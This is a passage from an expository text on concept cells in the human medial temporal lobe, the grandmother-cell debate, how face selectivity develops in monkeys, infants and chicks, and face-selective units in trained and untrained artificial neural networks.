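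A computation with a fixed number of steps can, in principle, be done without a loop. The three steps in the predictive coding table could be three layers of a feedforward network, each with its own copy of the same weights. The later activity of the button cell B would then belong to a different unit in a later layer. This fits the finding that very deep networks predict late IT responses better than shallow ones. But such a network needs new units for every step, while a brain can reuse the same cells. The drawback of reuse is that 30 spikes a second from one cell can indicate a very typical face at 90 milliseconds and a very unusual one at 130.

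## Are there cells for particular people or concepts?

Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe (MTL) are easier to interpret than face cells, because they fire when a patient sees one particular person and hardly at all otherwise. Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells if they respond to the same person or thing in many forms, such as photographs, drawings and names. The MTL, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, receives signals from the late stages of visual cortex. It includes the amygdala, the hippocampus, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex next to the hippocampus. The hippocampus is essential for forming memories of events.

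### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The best-known examples come from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the MTL, with fine wires that picked up the spikes of nearby neurons.

In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had evoked a response. In a second session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. The patients only had to indicate whether each picture contained a human face.

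The researchers recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that they couldn't separate. They counted a response only if a signal had at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and its firing exceeded the average background by five standard deviations. By this strict test, 132 signals responded to at least one picture. On average, these responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

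One neuron in a patient's hippocampus fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It fired weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, which included photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient fired in response to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of other people in the same costume.

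A third signal responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. These two responses alone are weak evidence for a concept, since the patient presumably confused the buildings because they look alike. But the signal also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower", which a shared shape can't explain.

To measure tolerance to different pictures, Quian Quiroga and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen picture of the person would evoke more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else. This proportion is 1 for the Aniston cell and would be about 0.5 for a cell that responded no differently to her than to anything else. They repeated the calculation with 99 random groups of pictures in place of the person's. In 51 of the 132 responsive signals, the real group scored higher than all 99 random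 ones. Eight of those 51 responded to two different people or things.

Only eight of the 132 signals responded both to a person or thing and to the written name, although the researchers tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions. The Berry cell is therefore an unusually clear case. A later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, counted a neuron as a concept cell only if it responded to both a picture and the corresponding name. Of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27%) met this criterion.

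### How concept cells differ from face cells

A weighted sum of facial features can't explain a neuron's response to a written name, which contains no facial features. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* extended this finding to sound, reporting single neurons that responded to a person's picture, written name and spoken name. Responses depended less on the form of presentation at later stages of the MTL. Some of the patients' neurons had developed these responses within a day or two, without years of experience with the person.

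Concept cells are also less sensitive to differences between pictures of their preferred person. Their firing is closer to all-or-none, whereas a face cell with a preferred axis changes its firing gradually. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that researchers could use the firing of concept cells to tell who was on the screen, but generally not which picture of that person it was. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, contrast this with IT cortex, where graded differences in firing distinguish one picture from another.

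The third difference is timing. Face cells begin to respond after about 100 milliseconds, but MTL neurons usually take around 300. Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga (2014) point out in *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses* that this is much later than expected from the direct connections between IT cortex and the MTL. They also note that the neurons fire only when the patient consciously recognises the picture. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008) found in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing* that MTL neurons that responded to fewer pictures tended to respond later.

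Concept cells therefore come late in the hierarchy and respond late. The extra 200 milliseconds would leave plenty of time for feedback but, as in IT cortex, a delay alone doesn't show that feedback is involved.

Monkeys have cells that link faces to memory much faster. In 2021, Sofia Landi, Winrich Freiwald and their colleagues reported that cells in a small area of the temporal pole (TP) responded to faces the monkeys knew personally. These cells distinguished between familiar individuals as quickly as cells in a general face-identity area did. When the experimenters gradually made a face visible, the response changed abruptly rather than in proportion, much as people suddenly recognise a friend in a blurred photograph.

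These cells are more like concept cells than ordinary face cells are in one respect, because their responses depend on whom the monkey has met. But the evidence for them comes from pictures, and showing that they are concept cells would require another kind of test, such as playing a familiar monkey's call. They also respond quickly, so recognising a familiar face probably doesn't always require the slow response of the human MTL.

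### What a hundred pictures can show

It is tempting to conclude that the Aniston cell responds only to Aniston, but a session with about 100 pictures can't establish this. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and a cell responds to 50 of them, or 0.5%. If the experimenter tests 100 of the 10,000 at random, the probabilities are roughly:

no response: 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

exactly one response: 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 0.30

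The cell responds to at least one of the 100 things with probability 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. In 77% of those cases (0.304 / 0.394), it responds to exactly one. So most of the cells that respond at all would seem to be for a single person, although 49 other things would also make each one fire. Showing more photographs of Aniston doesn't rule this out, because it tests whether the cell tolerates different views of her, not whether it responds to anyone else.

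A true grandmother cell would be hard to find by this method. If every cell responded to only one of the 10,000 things, and each thing had the same number of cells, 100 pictures would activate 1% of the cells. A session with 42 recorded signals would then have an average of 0.4 responsive signals.

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) reports that the actual number was 7.9. If grandmother cells explained this, the brain would need about 19 times as many of them for the things in the pictures as for an average thing. Some excess is likely, because experimenters choose celebrities, landmarks and relatives that the patient knows, but 19 times is a large excess.

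Waydo and colleagues estimated how many things a typical cell responds to. They assumed all cells share the same sparseness *a*, the fraction of things a cell responds to. For each possible value of *a*, they calculated how likely a session was to produce the observed number of effective pictures, then used Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into probabilities for *a*. They applied this method to 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients.

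The average estimate was 0.54% when a response had to exceed the background by five standard deviations, and 1.2% when three were enough. Waydo and colleagues considered a value between 0.2% and 1% most likely. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, 0.54% means that each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the MTL has about a billion neurons, a typical picture activates about 5 million.

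However, their assumption that all cells are alike doesn't fit the data well. With *a* = 0.54%, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive signals and 17.9 effective pictures. The actual averages were 7.9 and 16.4. The number of effective pictures is about right, but half as many signals responded as the formula predicts, so each must have responded to more pictures than expected.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this assumption with a later set of recordings. A model with a single sparseness for all cells fitted very badly, and one with two groups of cells fitted much better. In the hippocampus, 7% of cells responded to 2.6% of the pictures, and the other 93% responded to only 0.1%. The two-group model fitted well in the hippocampus but less well in other areas, especially the parahippocampal cortex.

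These numbers make it easy to see how recordings can give a distorted picture. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 such hippocampal cells with 100 pictures:

| Group | Cells | Respond to at least one picture | Respond to two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responsive (2.6%) | 70 | 65 | 52 |
| Less responsive (0.1%) | 930 | 89 | 4 |

The more responsive cells make up 7% of the total, but 42% of the cells that respond and almost all of those that respond more than once. A typical cell is far more selective than the cells an experimenter can study in detail. But even a cell that responds to only 0.1% of 10,000 things would respond to ten of them.

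The true figures could be even lower. Waydo and colleagues note that a bundle of four fine wires in the hippocampus has as many as 120 to 140 neurons within range, yet researchers usually identify only one to five. Many of the rest are silent during the session. Some of these may respond only to pictures that weren't shown, and others may play no part in recognition.

The usual comparison with monkeys also needs care. Waydo and colleagues contrast their estimate with a sparseness of about 33% in a part of the monkey's temporal lobe, but that figure comes from a different measure:

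(average rate)² / average of the squared rates

Suppose a cell fires 2 spikes to each of 99 pictures and 20 spikes to the hundredth. The measure gives 0.60, as if the cell responded to 60% of the pictures, even though only one evoked a strong response. Magyar and Collins warn that this measure can mostly reflect variation among weak responses. MTL neurons are probably much more selective than face cells, but not necessarily by the factor of about 60 that the two published figures suggest.

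### Could they still be grandmother cells?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Some of the signals they recorded responded to more than one person, and they had tested only a tiny part of what each patient knew. They also argued that if each cell responded to only one picture, they would have been very unlikely to find it in half an hour. The same group titled a 2008 paper *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

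The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thought that neuroscientists had given up on grandmother cells too quickly. In a 2009 article, he defended localist coding, in which each familiar word, object or person has dedicated cells. He argued that critics misunderstood how localist models behave. For example, in a localist model of reading, the unit for "blue" may become partly active when the network reads "blur", because the words share letters. The unit still represents "blue", and the network recognises the word by finding the most active unit. Similarly, a cell could fire to several actresses but represent only one of them.

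This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a weak second response refutes grandmother cells. But it makes the theory difficult to test, because a cell's responses no longer determine what it represents. David Plaut and James McClelland made a similar objection in their reply to Bowers, arguing that localist theories struggle to specify what a dedicated unit means. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied that localist and distributed codes are points on a continuum, so it makes more sense to measure how sparse a code is. *The Value of Failure in Science* adds that it isn't enough to show that grandmother cells are possible.

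Resemblance also can't explain some cells' responses to a second person or object. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. A localist could say that the cell represents the film, or that one picture reminded the patient of the other.

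If the second explanation is right, the responses should be delayed, because being reminded takes time. In an earlier experiment, MTL responses took an average of 409 milliseconds when patients had to recall a picture from a cue. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* reports an average of 253 milliseconds for neurons that responded to several related people or things. Recall therefore seems too slow to explain most of these responses, and a simpler explanation is that the neurons encode several related things directly.

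The activity of many MTL neurons together also suggests that individual neurons respond to related things. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed 25 patients 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. They trained a classifier to recognise a picture's category from the activity of the neurons, and it also worked on pictures it had not been trained on. This would be impossible if each neuron responded to only one thing and not at all to anything related. It could still be possible if each neuron coded for one thing but was partially activated by related things, as in Bowers's account.

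Whether a cell is for one person depends on whether the rest of the brain uses the cell's other responses. Lettvin's surgeon could find out by removing all the cells for one person, and researchers can do something similar in an artificial network. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, studied a network trained to recognise faces. Some of its units responded to only one of 50 celebrities, and others responded to several. When the researchers switched off all the single-person units, the remaining activity still distinguished the celebrities well, about as well as when they switched off a random 10% of all units, so the network didn't depend on its single-person units. Nobody can do this experiment in people, so we don't know whether the same is true of concept cells.

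### Related people or similar faces?

If a neuron responds to both Bill and Hillary Clinton, the obvious explanation is that the patient associates them with each other. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, suggest that a neuron may also respond to two people who have no connection to each other because they look alike.

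In one study, researchers showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. A neuron counted as an identity neuron if its firing differed between people and at least one person evoked a response two standard deviations above its average for all 50. Of the 155 neurons that met both criteria, 53 responded to one person and 102 to several, with an average of about 2.5 people.

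To measure how similar the faces were, Cao and colleagues passed the photographs through a network trained to recognise faces and condensed the activity of its units into a two-dimensional map, on which similar faces lie close together. For each neuron, they looked for regions of the map where its firing was higher than in 1,000 shuffled versions of its responses. For 42 of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, all of those people fell within a single region.

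A face cell fires more the further a face lies along its preferred axis, whereas a region cell might fire to fairly wide faces but not to very wide ones. Cao and colleagues found that an axis explained the responses of only a few MTL neurons, no more than expected by chance. Region cells are closer to the stored-example model that Chang and Tsao ruled out for face cells, except that a region can contain several people.

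To check whether association could explain the result, Cao and colleagues asked some of the patients to rate how closely each pair of celebrities was related, and then how alike they looked. The two ratings were correlated (0.40 on average), so a neuron that follows one will often seem to follow the other. Of 62 neurons that responded to several people, 16 followed only visual similarity, 6 only association, 21 both and 19 neither.

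The single-person neurons in Cao's study may not be the same kind of cell as Aniston neurons. Cao and colleagues tested whether each neuron's firing differed between people at a 5% significance level, so about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would have passed by chance. As many as half of the 155 identity neurons might therefore be false positives, though 155 is far too many for all of them to be. The 2005 study used a much stricter criterion for responses and showed each picture six times, while Cao and colleagues showed most pictures once.

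The researchers found better evidence that the regions are real by recording some of the same neurons while patients looked at photographs of strangers. For 26 neurons, some of the strangers fell within the region identified from celebrity faces, and the neurons fired more for these strangers than for the others. The difference was small (0.18 standard deviations), but the patients couldn't have associated people they had never seen before. Cao and colleagues also found separate groups of neurons for looks and for associations in another team's recordings of well-studied identity neurons.

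Wang and colleagues' artificial network makes this interpretation more plausible. It was trained only on faces and identities, with no information about marriages or films, yet many of its units responded to several people and showed the same kind of region tuning. Responses to several people can therefore arise without information about how those people are related.

The concept account is still tenable in a narrower form. Researchers can no longer treat a neuron's response to two people as a sign of an association, nor can they treat its response to many photographs of one person as proof of a concept, because photographs of the same person usually look alike. Names are a better test, because no region of a face map can explain why a neuron fires to the words "Halle Berry". Cao and colleagues tested faces, not names. But only a minority of selective MTL neurons have been shown to respond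 to names, and the rest could include many that respond to how a person looks.

Cao and colleagues propose that the region neurons are a step between the axes of face cells and the concepts of the MTL. The neurons' timing supports this. Those that followed visual similarity began to distinguish people after 264 milliseconds, those that followed association after 387, and those that responded to one person after 438. However, the neurons in the study of long-term associations responded after an average of 253 milliseconds, as early as Cao's visual ones. The two studies defined latency differently, so the order of the steps is still uncertain.

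### Does context change the response?

A cell that represents a person should respond to that person in any context. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested this in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), using two different stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that had responded to the person or place beforehand, 97% were unaffected by the story while patients learned it, and 100% when they recalled it.

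Quian Quiroga, who worked on the study, suggests that the brain stores a memory of meeting someone by activating a group of cells for the person together with other groups for details such as the place. In a statement from the Hospital del Mar research institute, he proposes that this independence from context could be one of the foundations of human intelligence, a claim that goes well beyond the experiment. Hippocampal memories in rodents depend strongly on context, but the human task used stories, which rats can't follow, so a fair comparison would need a task that both species can do.

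In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Their 16 patients read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?", then saw two pictures and chose the one that fitted the question better. For each session, the researchers had picked four pictures known to evoke responses. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished between the pictures, and 524 of these (88%) showed no overall effect of the question. One of these neurons fired to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was.

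Another 127 neurons distinguished between the questions but not the pictures. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness. This fits Quian Quiroga's proposal that separate cells represent the parts of a memory.

But the neurons are not completely independent of context. Bausch and colleagues used a strict significance level of 0.1%, so they could have missed weak effects of the question. They found that about 21% of the picture-selective neurons in the hippocampus depended on the question, compared with 7% of the other hippocampal neurons. One neuron responded only to the picture of a hamburger, but it fired more strongly when the patient had to think about when they had last seen a hamburger.

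## When do face-selective cells and units appear during learning?

An adult monkey has seen faces every day for years, so the tuning of its face cells might come from that experience or from wiring present at birth. Researchers can separate the two in animals only by testing very young ones or raising them in unusual conditions. With an artificial network, they can choose the training pictures, the architecture (how the units are arranged and connected) and the objective (the quantity that training improves).

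### Monkeys that grew up without faces

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and daily play with people, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They saw faces only in scans and viewing tests, which took up at most two hours a week and started when the monkeys were at least three months old. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys.

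By 200 days of age, fMRI showed face patches in all the control monkeys. In the face-deprived monkeys, the preference for faces over objects was weak, inconsistent or absent. The researchers measured consistency by correlating each monkey's maps of this preference from different scanning sessions. The average correlation was 0.86 for the controls and 0.66 for the deprived monkeys, but the maps included regions that prefer objects, which were stable in both groups. Without those regions, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.02.

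The rest of IT cortex developed almost normally. The deprived monkeys had patches for bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their hand patches were larger than the controls', averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202. This rules out a general delay in development or a lack of stimulation as the explanation, because either should have affected the other patches too.

IT cortex also had its usual map of the visual field, in which neighbouring places respond to neighbouring parts of the view. Arcaro and his co-authors think this map explains why face patches form in similar places in every monkey. When a monkey looks at a face, the face mostly activates the part of the map for the centre of its view. There, ordinary learning strengthens connections from features that often occur together, such as eyes and a mouth. Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019) argue in *Universal Mechanisms and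 the Development of the Face Network* that the same rules guide the development of the cortex in general, with no special programme for faces.

The explanation requires young monkeys to look at faces before they have face patches, and the controls did. In 19 pictures containing both faces and hands, the controls looked more at the faces, while the deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, so the preference for looking at faces also seems to be learned. But according to the review *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques raised without faces for several months still preferred faces. Arcaro and his co-authors reply that the deprived animals' preference in that experiment was not statistically significant.

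A more serious objection is that the monkeys might have been born with a face system that withered from lack of use, in which case experience would maintain face patches but not create them. Arcaro and his co-authors answer that nobody has found face patches at birth, and that a theory of innate patches that vanish without experience is almost impossible to falsify. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler explanation, but it doesn't show that the other one is wrong. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the face regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys had begun to see faces. This suggests that early experience is especially important, but it doesn't show whether that experience builds the patches or preserves them.

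A monkey without a detectable face patch could still have face cells. fMRI detects places where many cells share a preference, so it could miss a few face cells scattered among others. Testing this would require recordings from single cells in monkeys that had never seen a face.

### Face responses in infants

Normally raised monkeys develop face patches gradually over their first five or six months. Human infants seem to have similar regions early on, although humans mature much more slowly than monkeys. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022) built a scanning coil to fit infants' heads and showed faces, bodies, objects and scenes to infants between two and nine months old. The area where adults have the fusiform face area already responded selectively to faces. The occipital face area, which is further back, did not show a statistically significant preference. Infant measurements are noisy,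 so this doesn't show that the fusiform face area develops first.

Evidence for face selectivity depends on what faces are compared with. An earlier study, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, obtained usable scans from 9 of the 17 infants it tested and found regions that responded more strongly to faces than to scenes. Arcaro and his co-authors objected that these regions responded as strongly to objects as to faces. A face is compact, rounded and in the middle of the view, while a scene fills the whole view, so a region that responds most to small curved shapes would also respond more to faces than to scenes. Kosakowski's team avoided this problem by requiring a stronger response to faces than to objects and bodies, as well as scenes. They also report that maps of simple visual properties do not explain the stronger response to faces.

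The infant study doesn't control for experience, because even a two-month-old has seen many faces. It therefore doesn't contradict the monkey experiment. It shows that if infants learn to respond selectively to faces, they can do so within months.

Other studies disagree about when this happens. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024), Kosakowski and colleagues combined two sets of scans from a total of 65 infants, the youngest 2.6 months old. But *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, which measured electrical activity on the scalp, found face responses only after four months. The review *Face detection mechanisms* cites scalp recordings in which babies one to four days old responded selectively to face-like patterns. These patterns were very simple, though, and a brain could respond to two dots above a third without distinguishing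 real faces from other objects.

The brain may also encode categories other than faces early in life. In 2026, Clíona O'Doherty and colleagues reported that activity in the visual cortex of two-month-olds already distinguished common categories of objects. According to The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, these patterns of activity resembled those in two artificial networks trained to classify objects.

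### Chicks that had never seen a face

The best way to avoid both experience and long deprivation is to test an animal that can see and walk soon after hatching. In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) recorded from week-old chicks that had never seen a face. The experimenter wore a black mask, and the cages were non-reflective so that the chicks couldn't see themselves.

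The chicks saw the outline of a head with dark spots inside it. In the face-like version, two spots for eyes were above one for a beak. The other versions had the same three spots upside down or rearranged, or had only some of them. The three-spot patterns are almost identical in brightness and fineness of detail, so a preference for one of them must depend on how the spots are arranged.

Kobylkov and colleagues looked for neurons whose response to one pattern differed from their responses to all the others for at least 100 milliseconds. Of 540 neurons, 43 (8%) met this criterion for the upright face. When the researchers shuffled the trial labels, 3.7% of neurons (about 20) met the same criterion by chance. The excess is too large to be due to chance, but almost half of the 43 could be false positives.

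The result is less impressive when compared with those for the other patterns. 39 neurons were selective for the beak spot alone, nearly as many as for the face, and 33 were selective for each of two other arrangements. If this test shows that the chick brain has innate face neurons, it also shows almost as many innate neurons for a single spot.

The combined activity of all the recorded neurons provides better evidence for a face preference. A classifier trained on this activity identified the upright face in 24% of trials, compared with about 9% for guessing among the 11 patterns. Without the 43 face-selective neurons, it could not distinguish upright from inverted faces, partly because the researchers had chosen those neurons for distinguishing the two.

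The neurons were in a part of the bird brain that combines information from several senses and is involved in decisions. About a third of them began their longest face-selective period only after the picture had disappeared, so at least some were probably not detecting the face themselves. Kobylkov and colleagues did not show the chicks natural faces or ordinary objects. The experiment is good evidence that a brain can distinguish a face-like arrangement without having seen a face, but it doesn't show that chicks hatch with cells like those in monkey face patches.

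The findings from the chicks and the monkeys are compatible. A crude innate detector could make a young animal look towards faces, and experience could then produce the cells that tell faces apart. Arcaro and his co-authors don't think monkeys need such a detector, and their face-deprived monkeys, which preferred to look at hands, showed no sign of having one.

### The first face units

Researchers found face units in artificial networks without setting out to create them. In the most famous example, from 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Stanford and Google trained a network on 10 million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos. The network's objective was to reconstruct its input from the activity of its units while keeping most of them inactive. It repeated a sequence of weighted sums, pooling and normalisation three times.

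After training, Le and colleagues tested the units with 37,000 labelled pictures, about a third of them faces. For each unit they looked for the threshold that best separated faces from other pictures. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. They ran several controls:

| What did the classifying | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best unit after normal training | 81.7% |
| Best single linear filter applied to the picture | 74.0% |
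| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best unit with random weights | 67.0% |
| Always answering "not a face" | 64.8% |

These controls separate the effect of architecture from that of experience. The architecture alone gave an accuracy about 2 percentage points higher than always answering "not a face". Learning from pictures without faces added 5.5 points, and including faces added another 9.2. Faces might contribute more than this, because Le and colleagues removed them with an automatic detector, which must have missed some.

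The researchers didn't use labels to train the network, but they needed them to identify which of its many units was the face unit. The result therefore shows that face selectivity can develop without labels, but not that the network had set this unit apart from the others.

In 2015, Jason Yosinski and colleagues described a face detector in a network trained to classify photographs into 1,000 categories, none of which was "face". They built a program that displays the activity of every channel (a set of units that apply the same weights at different positions) while a person moves in front of a camera. One channel in the fifth layer became active wherever a human or animal face appeared, and its activity moved with the face.

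A face detector is useful for this objective even though no category is called "face". The training photographs contain many people, and a face is a good clue that a nearby object is, for example, a bow tie. Training adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors, and a unit that detects faces can help reduce them.

### Untrained networks and networks trained without faces

Le's network with random weights was barely better than always giving the same answer. So it was surprising when Baek and colleagues reported, in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), that face-selective units reliably appear in a network before any training. A classifier that used these units could detect faces.

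An untrained network has so many units that some are likely to be face-selective by chance. All faces have roughly the same layout, so a random weighted sum tends to give similar totals for most of them. In some units, that total will happen to be higher than the total for most other objects. The fifth layer of AlexNet, for instance, has 256 channels with 13 × 13 positions each, or 43,264 units. If their d′ values for faces form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, a d′ of 1 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.6% of the units, or 270, will exceed it.

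If this explanation is right, untrained networks should also contain units selective for other kinds of object whose members look alike. Baek and colleagues did find units selective for various non-face objects in the same untrained networks. A random network is therefore an important control for any claim that learning created a recognisable unit. The same control matters for sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for finding nameable features in networks.

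This result differs from Le's partly because of how selectivity was measured. A statistical test can detect a small but consistent preference for faces in a unit that would be poor at sorting faces from other pictures. A classifier can also combine hundreds of weak preferences, while Le and colleagues relied on one unit at a time.

An intermediate design is to train a network normally but without faces, like the monkeys in the earlier experiment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from AlexNet's training set. The network could still categorise faces and tell them apart without a significant loss in performance. It also had face-selective channels, but these were less specific to faces than those of a normally trained network.

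The two experiments used different standards, so they don't establish that monkeys need to see faces to develop face selectivity while networks don't. Arcaro and his colleagues looked for clusters of cells large enough to appear in a scan. Xu and colleagues looked for individual channels, and AlexNet has no equivalent of cortical distance, so similar channels can't cluster in one place. Deprivation reduced selectivity for faces in both experiments. The deprived monkeys might have had weakly face-selective cells, comparable to Xu's weak face channels, scattered through IT cortex.

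### What different objectives produce

A network trained only on objects can have face-selective units, but they may be of little use for recognising people. Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on objects did poorly at identifying faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly at recognising objects. They then trained one network on both tasks at once, without requiring it to keep them separate. It performed about as well as the two specialised networks.

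To find out whether the network used the same units for faces and objects, Dobs and colleagues switched off the channels that mattered most for one task and measured performance on both. Switching off the face channels caused many more mistakes on faces than on objects, and switching off the object channels did the reverse. They needed both tests because faces could have suffered more in the first one simply because identifying people is harder and any damage affects it first.

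The separation was clearest in the later layers, while the early layers served both tasks. This makes sense because both tasks need edges and textures, but in different combinations. Dobs and colleagues also found varying degrees of separation for other categories.

Their network had labels for faces. Jacob Prince, George Alvarez and Talia Konkle (2024) showed that a network can develop separate groups of units without any labels. They used contrastive training, in which the network receives two altered copies of each photograph, cropped or recoloured differently. Its objective is to give the two copies similar outputs while keeping its outputs informative about which photograph it was. The version they used, called Barlow Twins, minimises

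Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across many photographs, between output i for the first copy and output j for the second. The first term is small if each output gives the same value for both copies. The second is small if different outputs vary independently, and λ sets its importance. Two outputs that both measured the brightness of the picture would have a correlation near 1 and be heavily penalised, so training pushes them to measure different things.

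Nothing in this formula refers to faces, yet the trained network had units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. The researchers found these units by comparing responses to different categories, as in a brain scan. Switching off different groups of units impaired recognition of different categories. This is stronger evidence than selectivity alone, because it shows that later processing depended on these units. The brain may not need a face-specific objective either, although the photographs must contain enough variety for the categories to differ.

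Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, tested how much networks trained on objects can already do with faces. They trained only the last layer of five such networks to tell faces from objects. The networks then classified more than 97% of new pictures correctly. The activity of 10% to 20% of the units tested correlated significantly with correct classification of faces, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

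This last stage of training used 12,880 pictures of faces, so the networks had already been trained on faces when the researchers tested them. But every weight before the last layer was frozen during this stage, so the training changed only how the last layer combined its inputs. The researchers measured the units that supply those inputs, and the selectivity of these units must therefore have existed before the training on faces.

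It's less certain that the networks had learned from objects alone. Zhao and colleagues write that all the human faces in the original training photographs had been blurred. But the blurred version dates from 2021, and the standard weights for some of these networks are older, so those weights may well have come from training on pictures with visible faces. A second experiment is more reliable on this point, because the researchers trained the networks themselves on a smaller collection from which assistants had removed pictures of people and, in one version, animals too. The proportion of face units did not differ significantly between the versions.

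The networks' behaviour in the second experiment was less convincing. In the first experiment, they classified 13% to 20% of illusory faces as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. In the second, networks trained without people or animals classified 29% to 52% of illusory faces as faces, but also 24% to 41% of ordinary objects. In two of the five networks, the difference between illusory faces and ordinary objects was not significant.

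Zhao and colleagues also retrained the last layer to identify 1,000 people. The networks from the first experiment averaged 34% accuracy, and the best reached 45%. This is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but would be poor for a face recognition system. So the results of Dobs and Zhao are compatible. Features learned from objects contain a fair amount of information about identity, but much less than a network can acquire if identity is part of its objective.

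*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) trained a network on about 290,000 pictures of 12,000 people, then tested single units on people who were not in the training set. For some of these people, the best unit could distinguish them from everyone else with about 97% accuracy. Units could also distinguish attributes such as male and female, although the network had received no labels for them.

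One of those units might have looked like a concept cell if a researcher had tested it with a few dozen celebrities. Yet a typical unit was active for 57% of all faces, and a typical face activated 292 of the 512 units. The network used a population code in which some units happened to match a person or an attribute well. When the researchers kept only whether each unit was on or off, accuracy fell by 1 percentage point or less.

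### Which objectives match human judgements?

If several objectives produce face units, it would be useful to know which leads to a representation most like a person's. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the same architecture in six ways. Two networks learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces. Two learned to redraw their input, one with photographs and the other with generated faces. One learned to classify objects. The last learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the settings that produced a generated picture, such as the shape of the face and the direction of the light.

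The researchers asked 864 people to arrange six pairs of faces in order of how different the two faces in each pair looked. They ranked the same pairs by the difference in a network's activity, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. With six pairs, ρ = 1 − Σd²/35. If the network's ranking differs from the person's only by a swap of two neighbouring pairs, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94.

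All six networks did about equally well on randomly chosen generated faces seen from the front. This problem is common because faces that differ in shape usually also differ in colour and texture, so networks with quite different representations give similar rankings. Guo and colleagues solved it by searching for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, the networks trained to identify or redraw generated faces did worse than the others.

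The best network also depended on the kind of face. The networks trained on inverse rendering and on redrawing photographs did best on generated faces at different angles. The network trained to identify people in photographs did best on photorealistic faces, closely followed by the one trained to classify objects. Across all the tests, the networks trained on inverse rendering, identifying people in photographs and classifying objects tied for first. None of them predicted people's rankings as well as other people's rankings did.

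The strong result for object classification again suggests that a network can learn to represent faces well without a face-specific objective. But some networks may have done well only because their training pictures resembled the test pictures. Inverse rendering, for example, did especially well on faces from the generator that made its training images. The comparison used whole layers, so it doesn't show whether any network had units like face cells. All six networks were feedforward, so they couldn't reproduce the switch from detecting a face to identifying it that Shi and colleagues observed in monkeys.

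### Do recognisable units appear only in late layers?

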